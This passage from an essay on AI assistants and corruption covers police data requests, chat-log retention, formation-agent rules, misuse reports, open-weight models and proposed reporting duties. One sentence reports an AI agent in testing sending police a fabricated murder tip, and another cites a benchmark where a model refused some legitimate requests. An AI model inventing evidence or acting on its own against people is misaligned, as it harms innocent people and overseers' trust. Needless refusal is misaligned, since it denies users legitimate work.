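| Emergency | 10 | 28 | 0 |

The 2025 figures come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* and from Anthropic, and the 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Requests to OpenAI for content nearly doubled in six months, but in the second half of 2025 it disclosed content from only 84 accounts, or about one for every ten million weekly ChatGPT users. The totals do not separate bribery from other crimes, and they leave out conversations that police find on a suspect's phone or in his papers, as the FBI found Heppner's.

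Deleting a conversation does not always remove it from the company's servers. OpenAI normally deletes temporary chats within 30 days, but it can keep them longer for safety or legal reasons. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including logs that users had asked it to delete, according to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026). The order arose from a copyright dispute that did not involve most of those users, and it stopped applying to new conversations that September. In the same dispute, the district judge upheld an order that OpenAI give news publishers 20 million anonymised logs, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *Are AI Chatbot Prompts Discoverable*.

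A client who understood all this might prefer a lawyer, but many users evidently don't understand it. In a survey by DuckDuckGo, which markets itself on privacy, up to 75% of respondents did not know that the police could subpoena their chatbot conversations, according to TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree*. The logs may therefore help convict some corrupt users without having deterred them.

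### Would an AI company count as a formation agent?

An AI company may have the same duties as a formation agent, depending on how countries interpret the FATF definitions, which they wrote into law before AI agents could set up companies.

FATF defines a company formation agent by the service it provides, so a website that sells finished companies would fall under the definition even if an AI agent did all its filing.

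A general-purpose assistant that only drafts a company's founding documents probably would not count as a formation agent, because drafting is not among the services that FATF lists for such agents. But FATF's rules apply to lawyers and accountants when they "prepare for" the creation of a company as well as when they carry it out. A lawyer who drafts the founding documents can therefore have duties that an AI company does not have when its assistant produces the same documents.

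AI agents that submit the registry's form for a user are harder to classify. A regulator could say that the AI company is forming companies as a business. The AI company could reply that the user is filing the form himself and the agent is only a tool, like a browser that fills in his address. The AI company's reading seems more natural for a general-purpose agent, and the regulator's for a product advertised as a way to set up companies. Neither reading would cover the sham consultancy agreement.

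### Bans, misuse reports and calls to the police

Even without a duty to report bribery, an AI company can look for misuse, close accounts and contact the police. The main public accounts of this work are the companies' own misuse reports, which in 2025 dealt mostly with hacking, scams and covert influence campaigns. Anthropic's August 2025 report, for example, described a criminal who used Claude to extort money from at least 17 organisations. It also described North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep jobs at American technology companies, earning money for a government under sanctions. The North Korean case is closer to professional enabling of corruption than most of the others, but it isn't bribery.

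Corruption rarely appears in these reports, but that is little evidence of how often people ask for help with it. Scam networks send similar messages from many accounts, and malicious code can be recognised from its content, but a contractor who asks once for a consultancy agreement looks like thousands of honest customers.

AI companies developed their commitments to contact the police with violence in mind. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected the account of a user who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. Human reviewers looked at the account, and OpenAI banned it. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for telling the police. DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised.

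OpenAI then changed its procedure and said it would now refer such an account, according to The Logic. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* explains that a user no longer has to name a target or a time for OpenAI to do so. The ban had not kept the shooter off ChatGPT, because the shooter had opened a second account. Owen (2026) reports in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* that victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, and that a US judge has ordered the conversations made public over the company's objections.

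Anthropic also contacts the police in some cases. In October 2026, prosecutors charged a Florida woman whom the company had reported after its system flagged her conversations for human review. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, however, OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

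If an official asks an AI assistant to help him hide US$200,000 and it recognises what he wants, it will probably refuse, and the company might close his account. The company seems unlikely to call the police, because he isn't threatening anyone's life. But he is more exposed than he thinks, since the company may keep a record of his request. An accountant who turned him away might also remember the conversation for years, but would have to be willing to testify.

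### Models with no company watching

A user can avoid the company's log by running an open-weight model on his own computer. The developer then cannot report him, close his account or answer a subpoena about what he asked. The developer may have trained the model to refuse some requests, but users can alter their downloaded copies, and the developer cannot withdraw them.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Estimates vary with the test, but even a gap of a year would matter little for routine paperwork, which older models could already draft.

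Private use has drawbacks. The best open-weight models are too large for an ordinary laptop, so a small contractor would have to use a weaker one or rent a server. If he rents, the server company has his payment details and perhaps some record of what he did, even if it never looks at his questions. If he stays offline, he loses web search. If he uses the model through its developer's website, he again has to trust a company, possibly one in a country whose authorities he knows nothing about.

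Private use also does not remove evidence from the user's own computer. The Heppner documents came from a search of Heppner's home, so obtaining them did not depend on what Anthropic had kept.

Open-weight models probably suit an experienced fixer better than a beginner, because the fixer knows what he wants drafted and can correct a weaker model's mistakes. A customs officer who has never heard of a beneficial owner will more likely use the free assistant on his phone. Someone could still sell access to an open-weight model as a simple service for people like him, but the operator would then have customers, payments and perhaps logs that the police could find.

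### Where a new duty might go

Requiring AI companies to report suspected bribery would be the most direct way to restore the reporting that clients avoid when they use AI instead of lawyers. American child protection law offers a precedent, since it requires online services to report child sexual exploitation when they learn of it. OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. The law does not require services to search for this material, partly because courts might treat a required search as a government search, which would normally need a warrant.

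Bribery is hard to recognise in a conversation. In *TenetBench*, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 67% of improper requests and 2.5% of legitimate ones. If one request for business paperwork in 1,000 came from a corrupt user, and a company reported everyone the model refused at those rates, about 97% of its reports would concern honest people. Banks report innocent customers too, but they can first look at where the money went.

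Automated reports could also contain invented evidence. Anthropic disclosed that, during testing, one of its AI agents sent a police website a made-up witness tip about a murder. In a corrupt country, a report could reach the official's friends in the police. It could also name the wrong person, because a clerk who asks how to expose her minister's bribes would describe the same companies and payments as the minister's fixer. A narrower duty, limited to AI services that form companies, would avoid most of these problems but would not cover most of the paperwork.

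Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, developers should design AI agents to refuse orders that break important laws, and that the law should place duties on the agents themselves. They think an agent should be loyal to its user only within the law. They worry that agents without such limits would act as henchmen, doing for a powerful person what human staff might have refused to do.

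This would help most in organisations like Odebrecht, where an executive needed other people to delete records and send money. An agent that handles the accounts can see much of the scheme, whereas the contractor's assistant sees only one request. Laws also differ between countries and can be corrupt, so somebody has to choose which ones the agent obeys. Unless the law also covered open-weight models, users who disliked the limits could switch to those.

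Altman, by contrast, wants sensitive AI conversations to have protection similar to that for talks with doctors and lawyers. Dominguez Braswell's opinion gives the best reason for some such protection, which is that people confide in these systems, and those who cannot afford a lawyer now have less protection than those who can. OpenAI has taken a less protective position in court, arguing in August that a woman suing over her privacy had accepted terms that allow disclosure of prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two other users claim outside contractors have reviewed millions of private conversations.

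A new privilege could have an exception for crime, as lawyers' privilege does. But prosecutors would then have to prove that the exception applied, the obstacle investigators complained about in *The Puppet Masters*. Lawyers accept licensing and discipline in return for their privilege. An AI privilege without comparable duties would give corrupt clients a law firm's confidentiality without a lawyer who might turn them away. Protecting only what people prepare for a lawsuit, as the civil courts have done, seems a better compromise.

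Governments could check company ownership and payments more carefully instead of regulating advisers. A registry can verify a company's owners, and a bank can ask what a consultant did for US$200,000, without knowing whether a lawyer or an open-weight model wrote the contract. Of these proposals, only this one works equally well against every kind of adviser.

Bank checks have their own weaknesses. Nominees can pass identity checks, and in the experiments by Findley and colleagues, banks treated risky and harmless companies much alike. As convincing documents become easier to produce, banks will also have to rely more on calls, visits and payment records. Because that costs money, some banks may turn away small foreign firms altogether, including honest ones. Better checks would still make it harder for the road-repair contractor to move US$200,000 out of his firm's account, but they would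 do very little about the customs officer, whose drivers pay him in cash.
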